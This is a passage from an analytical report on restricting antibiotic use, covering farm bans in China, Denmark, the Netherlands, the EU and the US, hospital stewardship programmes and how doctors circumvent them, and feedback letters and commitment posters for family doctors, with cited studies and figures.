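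| Healthy people carrying *E. coli* with *mcr-1* | 14.3% (2016) | 6.3% (2019) |
| Hospital *E. coli* infections resistant to colistin | 1.7% (2015–16) | 1.3% (2018–19) |

Resistance fell sharply in animals, and the share of healthy people carrying the gene more than halved. The effect on illness was much smaller. The drop from 1.7% to 1.3% meant about 200 fewer resistant infections among the 59,385 in the later period. The main benefit was keeping colistin effective for future patients who have no other option.

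*Prevalence of mcr-1 in Colonized Inpatients, China, 2011–2019* (Shen, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) tracked the gene month by month in 13,630 stool samples from hospital patients, which shows when resistance began to fall more precisely than a comparison of two periods can. Fewer than 3% of samples contained the gene before late 2013. The share then rose to a peak in October 2016, began to fall the next month as farms started to cut back, and dropped steeply when the full ban took effect. From August 2018 it averaged 5.3%, still higher than at the start.

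This was far quicker than in Kronoberg, where trimethoprim resistance barely moved in two years. This may be because many Chinese patients kept picking up new resistant bacteria from food, which stopped when farming practices changed. Chinese doctors had also hardly used colistin, so little besides its use on farms favoured the gene. Doctors gained approval to use it in January 2017, and Shen and colleagues suggest that this may be why the gene hasn't returned to its earlier level.

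China had no comparison region without a ban, so other changes could have contributed to the fall. African swine fever killed a large part of the country's pigs from August 2018, but the steepest fall was over by then. *Mobile Colistin Resistance (mcr) Gene-Containing Organisms in Poultry Sector* also found a much smaller fall than Wang and colleagues found in chickens. It pools published samples of *E. coli* from Chinese poultry, in which 1,262 of 6,703 (about 19%) carried *mcr-1* before the ban and 335 of 2,689 (about 12%) afterwards. Pooled samples like these come from different farms in each period, and researchers may have chosen some farms because they expected to find the gene.

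*Withdrawal of Colistin Reduces Incidence of mcr-1-Harboring IncX4-Type Plasmids* reports that the ban had only limited effects on genes for resistance to other drugs in the same animals.

### Denmark and the Netherlands

Denmark has restricted farm antibiotics for longer than most countries. Emes and colleagues list its main rules: farmers need a prescription, vets may not profit from selling the drugs, and the government began banning growth promoters in the 1990s. Since 2010 the "yellow card" scheme has also limited how much each farm may use.

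The limit on vets' profits took effect in 1995, and the amount of antibiotic vets prescribed for treatment fell by about 40% within two years. That suggests vets had been prescribing partly for the income. But Denmark also restricted preventive prescriptions around the same time, so the profit limit can't explain the whole drop.

When farmers stopped using growth promoters, more newly weaned piglets had diarrhoea, and vets prescribed more antibiotics to treat it. *Examination of unintended consequences of antibiotic use restrictions in food-producing animals* describes one of the main fears about restrictions as being that animals will get more infections and farmers will use more antibiotics to treat them. In Denmark the extra treatment offset only part of the reduction. Total antibiotic use on farms fell by about half between 1994 and 2001, and the country went on to produce many more pigs.

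Some farmers replaced the antibiotics with high doses of zinc oxide, which also prevents diarrhoea in piglets. Zinc can favour antibiotic-resistant bacteria, because some of these bacteria also carry genes for resisting zinc. The EU banned medicinal zinc oxide for animals in 2022, partly because of the pollution it caused.

Under Denmark's yellow card scheme, the authorities originally set the limit on antibiotic use for pig farms at about twice the average. A farmer who exceeds it gets a warning and has to cut back within months. A farmer who doesn't cut back may face inspections at the farm's expense and eventually have to keep fewer animals. Antibiotic use in Danish pigs fell by about a quarter by 2011, though it later rose part of the way back.

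A limit on total use can encourage farmers to switch to drugs with smaller doses, including some that doctors need more. Denmark dealt with this by giving antibiotics different weights, so that a dose of a critical drug uses up more of the farm's allowance. Figures collected by Emes and colleagues show that tetracycline use in pigs fell sharply between 2015 and 2018, when the authorities began to count tetracyclines more heavily. Yet resistance to tetracyclines in *Campylobacter* and *Salmonella* from Danish patients nearly doubled between 2010 and 2018. Travel and imported food may explain some of this increase, since Danish rules affect neither.

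The Netherlands reached similar results without stopping vets from selling drugs. Its government aimed to halve farm use between 2009 and 2013. An independent authority compares each farm with others of the same type and each vet with other vets, and the heaviest users and prescribers have to improve. Sales fell by more than half by 2013 and by about 70% by 2020. Vets could still earn money on every sale, so the pressure from targets and comparisons must have outweighed much of the financial incentive.

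Neither country asked farmers to leave sick animals untreated. Tang, Caffrey and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of different approaches to antibiotic restriction in food-producing animals*, found that restrictions that still allow treatment seem to lower resistance about as much as complete bans. If that is right, a vet can stay loyal to a sick animal with little extra harm to the public, because most of the avoidable use is in animals that aren't sick.

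### European rules and imported meat

In the 1960s, Britain's Swann Commission recommended that farmers not use medically important antibiotics to promote animal growth. According to *Antimicrobial Resistance and Food Animals*, the European Union banned four families of growth promoters in 1999 and the rest in 2006.

EU Regulation 2019/6, which has applied since January 2022, goes further by restricting preventive use. Farmers may not use antibiotics routinely, or to make up for poor hygiene, bad housing or lack of care. A vet may prescribe an antibiotic to prevent disease only in exceptional cases and only for an individual animal. Vets may still prescribe treatment for a group when some animals are ill, but only if the infection is likely to spread and they have no good alternative.

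It is too early to credit the regulation with much of Europe's progress. Antibiotic sales in 25 European countries fell by 53% between 2011 and 2022, and nearly all of that fall came before the regulation applied. Britain, which has left the EU, has made similar progress. FarmingUK's *Animal antibiotic sales remain 56% below 2014 levels despite slight rise* (2026) covers British sales in 2025 and reports further reductions by pig and poultry farmers. The rules on prevention also depend on how the vet describes the case, much as hospital guidelines depend on how the doctor does. A vet who wants to help a client can usually find one sick pig in a large shed, and the other pigs then qualify for group treatment.

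The regulation also covers meat from outside the EU, under rules that took effect on 3 September 2026. *Brazil expects EU poultry exports to resume after audit* (Whitworth, 2026) explains that exporters may not use antimicrobials to promote growth or increase yield. They also may not use drugs that the EU reserves for people. The import rules don't include the EU's limits on preventive use, so a foreign farmer can still medicate healthy flocks in ways that a European competitor can't.

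Brazil was the first big test of the EU's rules. The EU took it off the list of complying countries in May, according to The Brussels Times' *EU decides to suspend imports of Brazilian meat from Thursday* (2026), and imports of Brazilian beef and poultry stopped when the rules took effect. In October the European Commission said it would propose readmitting chicken and honey but not beef, as Folha de S.Paulo's *Comissão Europeia sinaliza retomada das importações de frango e mel do Brasil* (2026) reports. Member states postponed a vote due on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *EU Postpones Vote on Brazilian Poultry and Honey Export Access* (2026).

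Brazil supplied 32% of the EU's imported poultry in 2024, so its farmers have a strong reason to comply. In effect, the EU has imposed a cost on some foreign farmers' antibiotic use that their own governments hadn't. But exporters can satisfy the rule by raising separate animals for Europe and changing nothing on their other farms. European shoppers would then eat meat from animals raised without growth promoters, but resistance in Brazil would continue much as before and could still reach Europe with travellers.

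### The United States

American regulators moved more slowly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed limits on penicillin and tetracyclines in animal feed in 1977, never imposed them, and withdrew the proposals in 2011. *The Most Medicated Bird on the Table* (2026), a fact sheet from the animal welfare group Farm Forward, recounts this history. In 2013 the FDA instead asked drug companies to stop labelling medically important antibiotics for growth promotion. The change took effect in January 2017, and farmers have since needed a vet's approval to use these drugs in feed or water.

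Sales of medically important antibiotics for farm animals fell by a third between 2016 and 2017. They then stayed roughly level, and were 6.1 million kilograms in 2023, according to CIDRAP's *FDA report shows small decline in sales of antibiotics for food-producing animals* (2024). In 2024 they rose by 16%, which left them 27% below their 2015 peak. The FDA cautions that sales figures don't necessarily show how much farmers gave to their animals. Farmers and feed mills may also have stocked up before the 2017 change, which would exaggerate that year's fall.

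The national total hides large differences between animals. Farm Forward calculates these changes from FDA data on sales per kilogram of animal:

| Animal | Change from 2016 to 2024 |
|---|---|
| Chickens | −55% |
| Cattle | −17% |
| Pigs | −13% |
| Turkeys | +14% |

The same federal rules applied to all four, so something else must explain why chickens did so much better. A few companies control most American chicken production, and many of them have sold chicken as free of antibiotics, so they had a commercial reason to change. Chicken producers can also use drugs that doctors don't. Medically important antibiotics made up only 56% of all antibiotics sold for American livestock in 2023, and much of the rest is drugs that chicken and cattle producers use against gut parasites or to improve digestion.

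Antibiotic sales for turkeys rose by 33% in 2024, and sales of tetracyclines for them rose by 65%. A respiratory virus that leaves turkeys open to bacterial infections was spreading through American flocks at the time, so at least some of the increase probably went to treating sick birds. But vets can also approve the same drugs for prevention. In 2026, the FDA counted more than 100 antibiotic products for feed that had no defined limit on how long farmers could use them. The agency has asked companies to add limits voluntarily.

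The environmental law group Earthjustice (2026) argues that most antibiotics sold in the United States go to whole herds and flocks for prevention, often over long periods. The sales data can't confirm this, because they don't record why a farmer used a drug. Wallace (2026) reports in *Greens' petition targets livestock antibiotic use* that more than 60 organisations petitioned the FDA in June to withdraw its approval of medically important antibiotics for preventing disease. If the FDA agreed, Denmark's experience suggests that vets would write more prescriptions for treatment, especially on farms that didn't also give animals more space, improve hygiene or wean later.

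## Restricting antibiotics in hospitals

Hospitals can control antibiotic use much more directly than governments can on farms, because nearly every dose comes from the hospital's own pharmacy. They do this through antibiotic stewardship, an organised effort to limit antibiotic use to the cases, drugs and durations that are justified. The stewards who run these programmes are usually infectious disease doctors and pharmacists.

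A 2019 federal regulation requires American hospitals to run antibiotic stewardship programmes, according to the CDC's *The Core Elements of Hospital Antibiotic Stewardship Programs* (2019). The Joint Commission and DNV-GL, which accredit hospitals, also have standards for stewardship. In 2018, 85% of acute care hospitals reported having all seven features that the CDC recommends, up from 41% in 2014. The CDC lets each hospital decide how strict to be.

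### Who can overrule whom

Most programmes combine several methods, which leave the treating doctor with different amounts of freedom:

| Method | What the steward can do | What the treating doctor can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | Refuse a drug on the restricted list | Choose any unrestricted drug, and in some hospitals give a first dose at night |
| Review after a day or two | Advise the doctor to change or stop the drug | Ignore the advice |
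| Automatic stop date | Fix in advance when an order expires | Renew the order |
| Local guidelines | Help write the hospital's standard treatments | Depart from them for a particular patient |

*Evaluation of a successful fluoroquinolone restriction intervention among high-risk patients* describes how approval works at the University of Wisconsin's hospital. The ordering software blocks a restricted drug until the doctor has paged a steward, who is available from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. Overnight, treating doctors can give a dose at their own discretion. Some patients are exempt, including those for whom an infectious disease specialist has already recommended the drug.

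*Investigation on the Use and Preauthorization of Carbapenems at A National Hospital* describes a Vietnamese hospital where a pharmacist and doctor who disagree discuss the case until they settle on a treatment, but the head of the department can approve the carbapenem in an emergency. *Effect of Financially Punished Audit and Feedback in a Pediatric Setting* describes a Chinese children's hospital that sorts its antibiotics into three grades. Any doctor can prescribe the first and senior doctors can prescribe the second, but every doctor needs an expert committee's approval to prescribe the third.

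Later review leaves the first choice of drug to the treating doctor. Doctors follow the reviewers' advice in 70% to 90% of cases, according to *Antimicrobial stewardship*, a 2011 review. The CDC distinguishes this method from an antibiotic "timeout", in which the treating team reviews its own prescription. In one trial the CDC cites, timeouts improved the choice of drug but didn't reduce total antibiotic use.

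Stop dates help when a drug continues only because nobody has thought about stopping it. *Implementing an Antibiotic Stewardship Program* (Barlam, Cosgrove and colleagues, 2016), a guideline from two American professional societies, describes a hospital where vancomycin orders expired after three days. Doctors had continued the drug without laboratory evidence of an infection that needed it in 25% of cases, and this fell to 11% with the stop date. Barlam and colleagues warn that hospitals need a safeguard against accidentally stopping a drug that a patient still needs.

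Local guidelines tell doctors which drug to try first, based on the resistance seen in their hospital. Some laboratories support these guidelines by reporting test results only for the preferred drugs. This applies Diamant and colleagues' recommendation of coarser information.

### One patient, two decisions

Suppose the clinic sends the 70-year-old woman with the suspected kidney infection to a hospital with rules like Wisconsin's, and she arrives at nine in the evening. The doctor wants to give her meropenem, a carbapenem. Doctors try to save these very broad-spectrum drugs for infections that resist most other antibiotics. The software blocks the order, so the doctor pages the steward.

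If the patient's blood pressure is falling dangerously, the steward should approve the request for meropenem. *Antibiotic stewardship in the ICU* recommends broad-spectrum treatment within one hour when doctors suspect septic shock, and advises keeping carbapenems, such as meropenem, for patients who are very likely to have certain highly resistant bacteria. But suppose her blood pressure is normal, she has no history of resistant infections, and a narrower drug would work in 92 of 100 such patients and meropenem in 99 (these numbers are invented). The steward refuses meropenem and suggests the narrower drug.

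Here the doctor's loyalty to the patient conflicts with the restriction on meropenem. The narrower drug would fail in eight of 100 such patients, and meropenem in one. Most of the patients it failed would recover after a switch, but a few might become much sicker first. The doctor can accept the narrower drug, ask a specialist to see the patient, or look for another unrestricted drug that is nearly as broad. The doctor could also wait until after 11 p.m. and give meropenem without asking, but that would delay her treatment by two hours.

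Suppose instead that she arrives at midnight and gets the meropenem. Two days later she feels better, and the laboratory has found *E. coli* that ordinary antibiotic tablets will kill. The steward advises switching to the tablets and stopping after a week. The doctor may be reluctant to change a treatment that is working, and is free to refuse. But the switch now has almost no downside for the patient, and it takes her off the drip.

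Doctors therefore have to seek approval when they know least and the patient may have most to lose. By the time of a later review, test results have often removed most of the conflict, which may be one reason hospitals use review more. In *Antimicrobial stewardship programs in a network of Canadian acute care hospitals* (2025), 89.9% of the programmes reviewed prescriptions and 37.1% required approval for specific drugs. Among American children's hospitals, 53% relied mainly on review, 5% mainly on approval and 42% on a mixture, according to *Strategies, personnel, and diversity of pediatric antimicrobial stewardship programs* (2025).

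### What happens to patients

The largest body of evidence is in *Improving how physicians working in hospital settings prescribe antibiotics*, a 2017 review by Davey and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research. The review covers 221 studies, 58 of which were randomised trials.

| Outcome | Without the programme | With the programme | Randomised trials |
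|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated according to hospital policy | 43% | 58% | 29 |
| Length of antibiotic treatment | 11.0 days | About 9 days | 14 |
| Deaths | 11% | 11% | 28 |

Patients also went home about a day earlier. The uncertainty range for deaths, based on 15,827 patients, runs from one fewer per 100 patients to no difference, so a large increase is unlikely. Most of the trials (62%) had a high risk of bias, but the main results were similar in the better ones.

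This is strong evidence that hospitals can cut a lot of antibiotic use without harming patients, but weaker evidence about restricting drugs, because the trials that measured compliance with policy mostly tested advice and other help for doctors. One trial and six other studies raised concerns that restriction delays treatment and damages trust between specialists and the doctors treating the patient.

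A hospital can reduce delay by letting doctors start a restricted drug and checking the order afterwards, but treatment can be interrupted. Smith, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of a hybrid antimicrobial restriction process*, studied an American hospital that let doctors order restricted drugs provisionally. Treatment lapsed in 24% of the cases where a specialist's order was supposed to follow the provisional one.

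One recent programme goes further than most by letting stewards stop a drug over the treating doctor's objection. *Reaching high-hanging fruit in antimicrobial stewardship* (Khan, Krichavets and Feldmesser, 2024) describes its first year at a New York hospital. The steward discusses the case with the treating team and, if still unconvinced, gives notice that the order will end. The team has 24 hours to appeal to the steward. If that fails, the team can ask for a formal specialist consultation or go to the head of infectious diseases.

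Stewards reviewed about 278 cases and withdrew 54 drugs from 36 patients, mostly because treatment had gone on too long or there was no evidence of infection. Doctors appealed 17 of the withdrawals and lost 14 of the appeals. Four patients developed new infections within 30 days and six died, all after doctors had ended life-prolonging treatment. Khan and colleagues attributed none of these infections or deaths to the withdrawals, but one patient developed a bloodstream infection the day after stewards withdrew a drug that was unsuitable for failing kidneys but may have been suppressing the bacteria.

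With so few patients and no comparison group, the study can't show that overruling doctors is safe. The hospital also couldn't tell whether patients later died or were admitted elsewhere.

Stewardship may save lives in hospitals with few specialists. At an Ethiopian hospital described in *Half of Prescribed Antibiotics Are Not Needed*, 7% of patients died while stewards reviewed prescriptions and 15% died after the reviews ended. The researchers think the specialist's help with diagnosis may explain part of the difference. The difference is too large to attribute to better prescribing without a randomised trial, because the patients in the two periods may have differed.

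### Restriction compared with persuasion

Restriction seems to work faster. Barlam and colleagues cite an earlier edition of the Cochrane review in which restrictive measures had a 32 percentage point larger effect on prescribing after one month. After a year, the two approaches did about equally well. That edition recommended restriction when the need was urgent, such as during an outbreak.

Direct comparisons of prior approval and later review have had conflicting results. Barlam and colleagues describe an academic hospital where antibiotic use had been falling under an approval rule and began to rise after the hospital replaced the rule with later review. The CDC, however, cites two comparisons that favoured review. The two methods also prevent different kinds of waste. Approval can stop a needless course from starting, but it does little about patients staying too long on drugs that don't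 need approval, which a reviewer can catch.

The quality of the advice depends a lot on who gives it. At one hospital that Barlam and colleagues describe, a pharmacist and a senior specialist gave appropriate recommendations 87% of the time, compared with 47% for the trainee specialists who covered the other hours. The Cochrane review found that feedback made persuasion more effective and that persuasion made restriction more effective, so a hospital can use persuasion and restriction together.

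Two American trials published in 2024 under the name INSPIRE tested whether software could persuade doctors at 59 hospitals to use narrower antibiotics. When a doctor ordered a broad-spectrum drug for pneumonia or a urinary infection, the software estimated that patient's risk of a resistant infection. If the risk was below 10%, it recommended a narrower drug, which the doctor was free to decline. Early use of broad-spectrum drugs was 28% lower for pneumonia and 17% lower for urinary infections than under ordinary stewardship, with no sign of harm to patients. Many of these doctors had presumably been overestimating the danger to their patients, and they could correct that mistake without being less loyal to them.

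### *C. difficile* and resistance

Stewardship probably reduces *C. difficile* infections. In seven studies in the Cochrane review, infections fell by a median of 49%, though the reviewers were very uncertain of this figure. Barlam and colleagues are more confident and recommend limiting the drugs most likely to cause the infection. They describe a hospital where better infection control alone didn't lower infection rates, but rates fell once doctors used fewer high-risk antibiotics. The benefit goes largely to the hospital's own patients, including those who would otherwise have taken the drugs.

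The evidence on resistance is much weaker:

| Type of infection | Studies | Median change | Range for the middle half of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. difficile* | 7 | −49% | −81% to −19% |
| Resistant gram-negative bacteria, such as *E. coli* | 11 | −13% | −35% to +25% |
| Resistant gram-positive bacteria, such as *S. aureus* | 9 | −19% | −50% to +23% |

This isn't surprising, given how slowly resistance fell in Kronoberg. New patients also keep bringing in resistant bacteria from outside, where the hospital's rules have no effect.

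Restricting one antibiotic can also increase resistance to another. Barlam and colleagues describe a hospital that began to require approval for cephalosporins. Fewer patients then had *Klebsiella* resistant to one of those drugs, but doctors prescribed more imipenem, a carbapenem and a more valuable drug, and imipenem-resistant *Pseudomonas* rose by 69%.

### Ways round the rules

Doctors who want a restricted drug can wait until nobody is there to refuse it. LaRosa, Fishman and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluation of Antimicrobial Therapy Orders Circumventing an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program*, studied a hospital that required approval only between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m. In the first hour after approval closed, 57.0% of antibiotic orders were for restricted drugs, compared with 49.9% during the rest of the day. If doctors were holding orders back, then by a rough calculation about a quarter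 of the restricted orders in that hour would have been extra.

These orders were also less likely to continue the next day. Among surgical patients, 60.0% of the restricted treatments ordered in that hour continued, compared with 98.1% of those ordered an hour earlier. LaRosa and colleagues conclude that more of the late orders were unnecessary or contrary to guidelines. The comparison is somewhat unfair because a steward had already approved the earlier orders. Still, the evidence as a whole makes it likely that prescribers waited deliberately.

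Closing this gap would mean more calls at night. *Overnight Meropenem Approval at Stand-Alone Children's Hospital* (Hellner, Stimes and Palazzi, 2026) describes the opposite change at Texas Children's Hospital. Specialists there were getting too many overnight requests for meropenem, so in November 2023 the hospital began letting doctors give one dose between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. without approval. To continue the drug, they had to consult a specialist in the morning. A doctor can still avoid review for one night, but a very sick child doesn't have to wait for treatment.

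Overstating how ill a patient is would be harder to detect. In *Inaccurate Communications in Telephone Calls to an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program* (2006), Linkin, Paris and colleagues compared what doctors told stewards with patients' medical records. At least one type of information was wrong in 39% of calls. A follow-up study, *Effect of communication errors during calls to an antimicrobial stewardship program* (2007), linked such errors to wrong advice about treatment.

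Nobody has shown how many of these errors were deliberate. A tired doctor can misremember which drugs a patient is taking. Errors were also about twice as likely when a trainee specialist took the call instead of a pharmacist, which suggests that they depend partly on who is listening. The Ethiopian evidence gives more reason to suspect deliberate misreporting, because doctors there frequently justified antibiotics by citing "febrile neutropenia", a dangerous combination of fever and too few white blood cells, in patients with no record of either.

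Having to justify a drug can also change what doctors record. In *A pseudo-outbreak of nosocomial infections*, Calfee, Brooks and colleagues report that recorded hospital-acquired infections abruptly rose by 30% at an American teaching hospital after it introduced an antibiotic control programme. *Antibiotic controls set loose a pseudo outbreak* explains that the threshold for diagnosing an infection had changed, and that some of the diagnoses were "gray zone" calls. The doctors may have been honest, because a borderline case can reasonably be diagnosed either way. But having to justify the drug gives doctors a reason to diagnose an infection when they are in doubt.

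The easiest way around a restriction is to switch drugs, which often breaks no rule. At the New York hospital, treating teams ordered another antibiotic after 11 of the 54 withdrawals. In eight of these cases they replaced an intravenous antibiotic with tablets, which may have been a sensible compromise. The hospital later let its stewards cancel inappropriate replacements immediately.

### Whether stewardship is rationing at the bedside

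A steward who refuses a drug overrules the patient's own doctor, partly for the benefit of other people, and may never have seen the patient. Levinsky could have accepted a published list of restricted drugs, but refusing a drug to one patient over the phone is closer to the bedside rationing he opposed.

The usual reply is that most of the antibiotic use that stewards prevent wouldn't help the patient. Jamrozik and Heriot argue that the conflict between patient and community can disappear in such cases, and the unchanged death rate in the Cochrane review supports this. Stopping an antibiotic after the infection has gone isn't rationing. But this reply doesn't cover the woman with the kidney infection on her first night, because the broader drug was slightly safer for her.

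A better defence in cases like hers is that the treating doctor can remain fully on the patient's side because someone else represents everyone who might suffer from resistance. This arrangement needs a fair way to settle disagreements. The New York appeals provide one for doctors, but patients cannot appeal, and the specialists who hear the appeals belong to the same field as the steward.

Yen and Cutrell (2021), in *Antimicrobial ethicists*, identify two ethical dangers in approval and review. Stewards may limit the prescriber's autonomy too much, and doctors may withhold or distort information to get what they want. They propose basing decisions on standards that the hospital's doctors have agreed on in advance. They describe a hospital where doctors who had resented earlier limits accepted shorter courses once these became an agreed "expected practice".

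The objection that restrictions limit autonomy seems weaker than doctors sometimes suggest. The restrictions mostly limit the doctor's freedom, which matters morally because the doctor may know something about the patient that the antibiotic steward doesn't. That reason doesn't apply to a surgeon who continues an antibiotic out of habit.

### The stewards' own conflicts

Stewards have to correct colleagues whose cooperation they will continue to need. Jamrozik and Heriot point out that changing a colleague's prescription implies criticism, so stewards may hold back from recommending or enforcing the best treatment to avoid conflict. A steward who gives way to a senior surgeon, like a junior doctor who continues a senior's needless antibiotic, puts working relationships before the patient and the public.

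Stewards seem to find it especially awkward to oversee their own specialty. In *Pediatric infectious disease physician perceptions of antimicrobial stewardship programs* (2023), almost 60% of specialists either disagreed that stewards should oversee infectious disease colleagues or were unsure. The share was similar whether or not the specialists worked as stewards themselves.

Stewardship also depends on good relationships. Khan and colleagues stress that their hospital gave stewards the power to stop drugs only after years of building trust, and that the stewards rarely use it. Some junior doctors were grateful for this power because it gave them a way to stop treatment that their seniors wanted to continue. Many programmes now give advice in person, which doctors call "handshake stewardship". Stewards at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia make in-person rounds three times a week, according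 to *Identified needs in antimicrobial stewardship education for pediatric advanced practice providers* (2026).

Stewards may also face a conflict over money. The CDC tells hospital managers, who decide how many stewards to employ, that stewardship often pays for itself, partly by reducing spending on drugs. A steward under pressure to show savings could restrict an expensive drug that a patient needs, which is close to what Angell feared from insurers. The CDC advises hospitals to choose which drugs to restrict in order to improve treatment, not to save money. In the survey of paediatric specialists, neither stewards nor their colleagues thought their programme put costs ahead of patients, but the treating doctors might answer differently.

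## Feedback, targets, prices and law outside hospitals

A family doctor can prescribe an antibiotic for a cough without anyone's approval, and no steward reviews the decision two days later. Most human antibiotic use starts with consultations like this. Health authorities try to reduce it by changing the feedback doctors get, what they must justify, what they earn or what the law allows. Most of these measures change the conditions in which doctors act on their loyalty to patients, and hardly any require them to be less loyal. The measures therefore work best against prescriptions that don't help the patient anyway.

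### Letters that compare doctors with their peers

In September 2014, England's Chief Medical Officer wrote to 3,227 GPs whose practices prescribed more antibiotics than 80% of others in their area. Hallsworth, Chadborn and colleagues had identified 1,581 such practices and randomly chosen 791 to get the letter, in a trial reported in *Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics* (2016). The Behavioural Insights Team, which helped run the trial, reports that the letter told GPs "the great majority (80%)" of local practices prescribed less than theirs. It also suggested that they give self-care advice, offer delayed prescriptions and discuss the problem with colleagues.

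Over the next six months, patients of these practices received 127 antibiotics per 1,000 people, compared with 131 at the practices that got no letter. This 3.3% reduction amounted to about 73,000 prescriptions. That is less than one prescription a week for each GP, but a letter costs very little to send.

The researchers couldn't tell whether the missing prescriptions were unnecessary. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Reminder letters sent to GP practices cut antibiotic prescribing by 3.3%* quotes the objection that some doctors prescribe more because of the patients they have. The trial adjusted for patients' age and sex but not for how ill they were, so some letters may have gone to doctors who were prescribing sensibly.

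A similar letter worked about as well in Ontario. Masucci, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), in *Mailed Audit and Feedback for Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, analysed a trial of 4,879 family doctors, most of whom were sent a letter comparing their prescribing to older patients with that of their peers. Prescribing fell by 5% relative to doctors who got no letter, and the programme cost 5.50 Canadian dollars per doctor. There was no sign that more patients suffered from going untreated, but the evidence does not rule this out, because the estimated change in the cost of treating such harms ranged from a fall of about 10,500 dollars per doctor to a rise of about 9,700.

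Feedback doesn't always reduce prescribing. JournalFeed's *What Works (or Not) to Reduce Antibiotic Prescribing?* summarises a Swiss trial in which doctors received quarterly reports. In the second year, the median was 8.2 antibiotic prescriptions per 100 consultations for these doctors and 8.4 for doctors without reports. Swiss doctors already prescribed relatively little, which may have left less to cut. *Adding to the mix*, from SHEA, an American society of infection control specialists, also notes that the data arrived late and didn't show which prescriptions were inappropriate. Doctors in the German state of Hesse have received their own figures every quarter for years, but *Factors influencing antibiotic prescribing (EVA Study) among office-based physicians in Hesse, Germany* suggests that the reports may be too long or confusing for many of them to use.

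These letters can work without making doctors less loyal to their patients. Most American doctors in the Pew survey thought they prescribed better than their peers, and a letter can correct that belief. Doctors also learn from it that others, who presumably care about their patients just as much, manage with fewer antibiotics. But British practices that prescribed less saw slightly more pneumonia, so the example of other doctors doesn't prove that prescribing less is free of risk.

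### Promises and explanations

*Nudging Guideline-Concordant Antibiotic Prescribing* (Meeker, Knight and colleagues, 2014) tested whether a public promise would make clinicians more careful about prescribing antibiotics. Fourteen clinicians at five Los Angeles clinics took part. For 12 weeks, seven of them displayed a poster-sized letter in their examination rooms, with their photograph and signature. In it, they explained that antibiotics don't cure viral infections and can cause side effects, and promised to avoid prescribing them "when they are likely to do more harm than good".

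The researchers counted antibiotics given for illnesses that don't call for them:

| | Before | While the posters were up |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with posters | 43.5% | 33.7% |
| Clinicians without posters | 42.8% | 52.7% |

The posters therefore seem to have lowered the rate by almost 20 percentage points (p = .02). But half of that difference comes from a rise in prescribing among the clinicians without posters, and only 235 patients visited during the 12 weeks. Meeker and colleagues found no sign that clinicians changed their diagnoses to justify antibiotics.

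A much larger English trial found no clear reduction in prescribing from the posters. Sallis, Bondaronek and colleagues (2020), in *Prescriber Commitment Posters to Increase Prudent Antibiotic Prescribing in English General Practice*, randomised 196 practices or groups of practices. With posters alone, practices prescribed an estimated 5.7 more antibiotics per 1,000 people, with a range from 9.8 fewer to 21.1 more. English GPs usually have 10 minutes per patient, compared with 20 for American doctors, so the GPs may have had too little time to explain a refusal. Some GPs may also never have made the promise, because the English posters carried no signature and somebody else at the practice could have sent in the photographs. In Los Angeles, a researcher visited the clinics to get each clinician's consent and photograph.

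The clinicians promised to be good doctors to the patient in the room. The posters made this duty public without requiring any sacrifice for strangers.

CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* describes a later trial by several of the Los Angeles researchers, with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Los Angeles and Boston. The trial tested three measures, alone and in combination, for 18 months. In one, the ordering software suggested treatments other than antibiotics. In another, clinicians who ordered an antibiotic had to type a reason, which went into the patient's record. The third was a monthly email comparing each clinician with the "top performers", those who prescribed the fewest inappropriate antibiotics. All the clinicians, including the controls, received some education about the guidelines.

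The table gives the share of visits that ended with an antibiotic for a cold, bronchitis or flu. The figures for the following year come from a separate analysis, so they don't match the earlier ones exactly.

| Measure | Start | After 18 months | Change beyond the controls' | Year after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (controls) | 24.1% | 13.1% | | 14.2% to 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | −5.0 points | 7.4% to 8.8% |
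| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | −7.0 points | 6.1% to 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | −5.2 points | 4.8% to 6.3% |

Written justification and peer comparison had statistically significant effects, but suggested alternatives did not. Jason Doctor, one of the researchers, writes in *Making Better Antibiotic Prescribing Decisions* that peer comparison reduced inappropriate prescribing by 81%. That figure isn't adjusted for the controls, whose rate nearly halved without any of the measures. Perhaps the education helped them, or they were more careful because they knew researchers were watching. Either way, peer comparison accounts for only about 5 of the 16 percentage points.

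Once the measures ended, prescribing rose again in all three groups while it kept falling among the controls. The gap between the controls and the clinicians who had written justifications shrank from about 8 points to less than 2. Having to give a reason had apparently made these clinicians avoid poorly justified prescriptions without changing their minds about them. Only the peer comparison group was still significantly better than the controls a year later. The researchers suggest that careful prescribing may have become part of these clinicians' self-image. Debra Goff, a stewardship pharmacist who wasn't involved, told CIDRAP that "public shaming works" and that doctors are competitive.

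The gains from feedback can fade too. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* followed 29 American practices that had received education and peer comparison. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics at 35.2% of visits for respiratory illness before the programme and 23.0% during it. In the 14 months after the feedback stopped, the rate rose to 28.9%, reversing about half of the improvement.

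### Waiting and testing

A delayed prescription protects the patient if the illness gets worse, so the doctor has less to fear from advising the patient to wait. *Qualitative study on doctors' perceived barriers and facilitators* (Rinaldi, Petrocchi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that patients with respiratory infections who wait are generally satisfied, and that their illness is neither longer nor more severe. In a 2017 Cochrane review by Spurling and colleagues, 93% of patients took antibiotics when the doctor prescribed them for immediate use, 31% when the prescription was delayed and 14% when there was none. Delayed prescriptions therefore greatly reduce antibiotic use when they replace immediate ones, but increase it somewhat when the doctor would otherwise have prescribed nothing.

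Rinaldi and colleagues interviewed 21 family doctors in Italian-speaking Switzerland, where doctors don't formally use delayed prescriptions. All 21 opposed them. They wanted to keep control of the decision, feared that communication with patients would suffer, and preferred to see the patient again. Yet doctors in the region already use what they call the "stock antibiotic", an ordinary prescription with spoken advice to wait and see. They reserve it for patients they consider reliable, but those patients can still take the drug right away.

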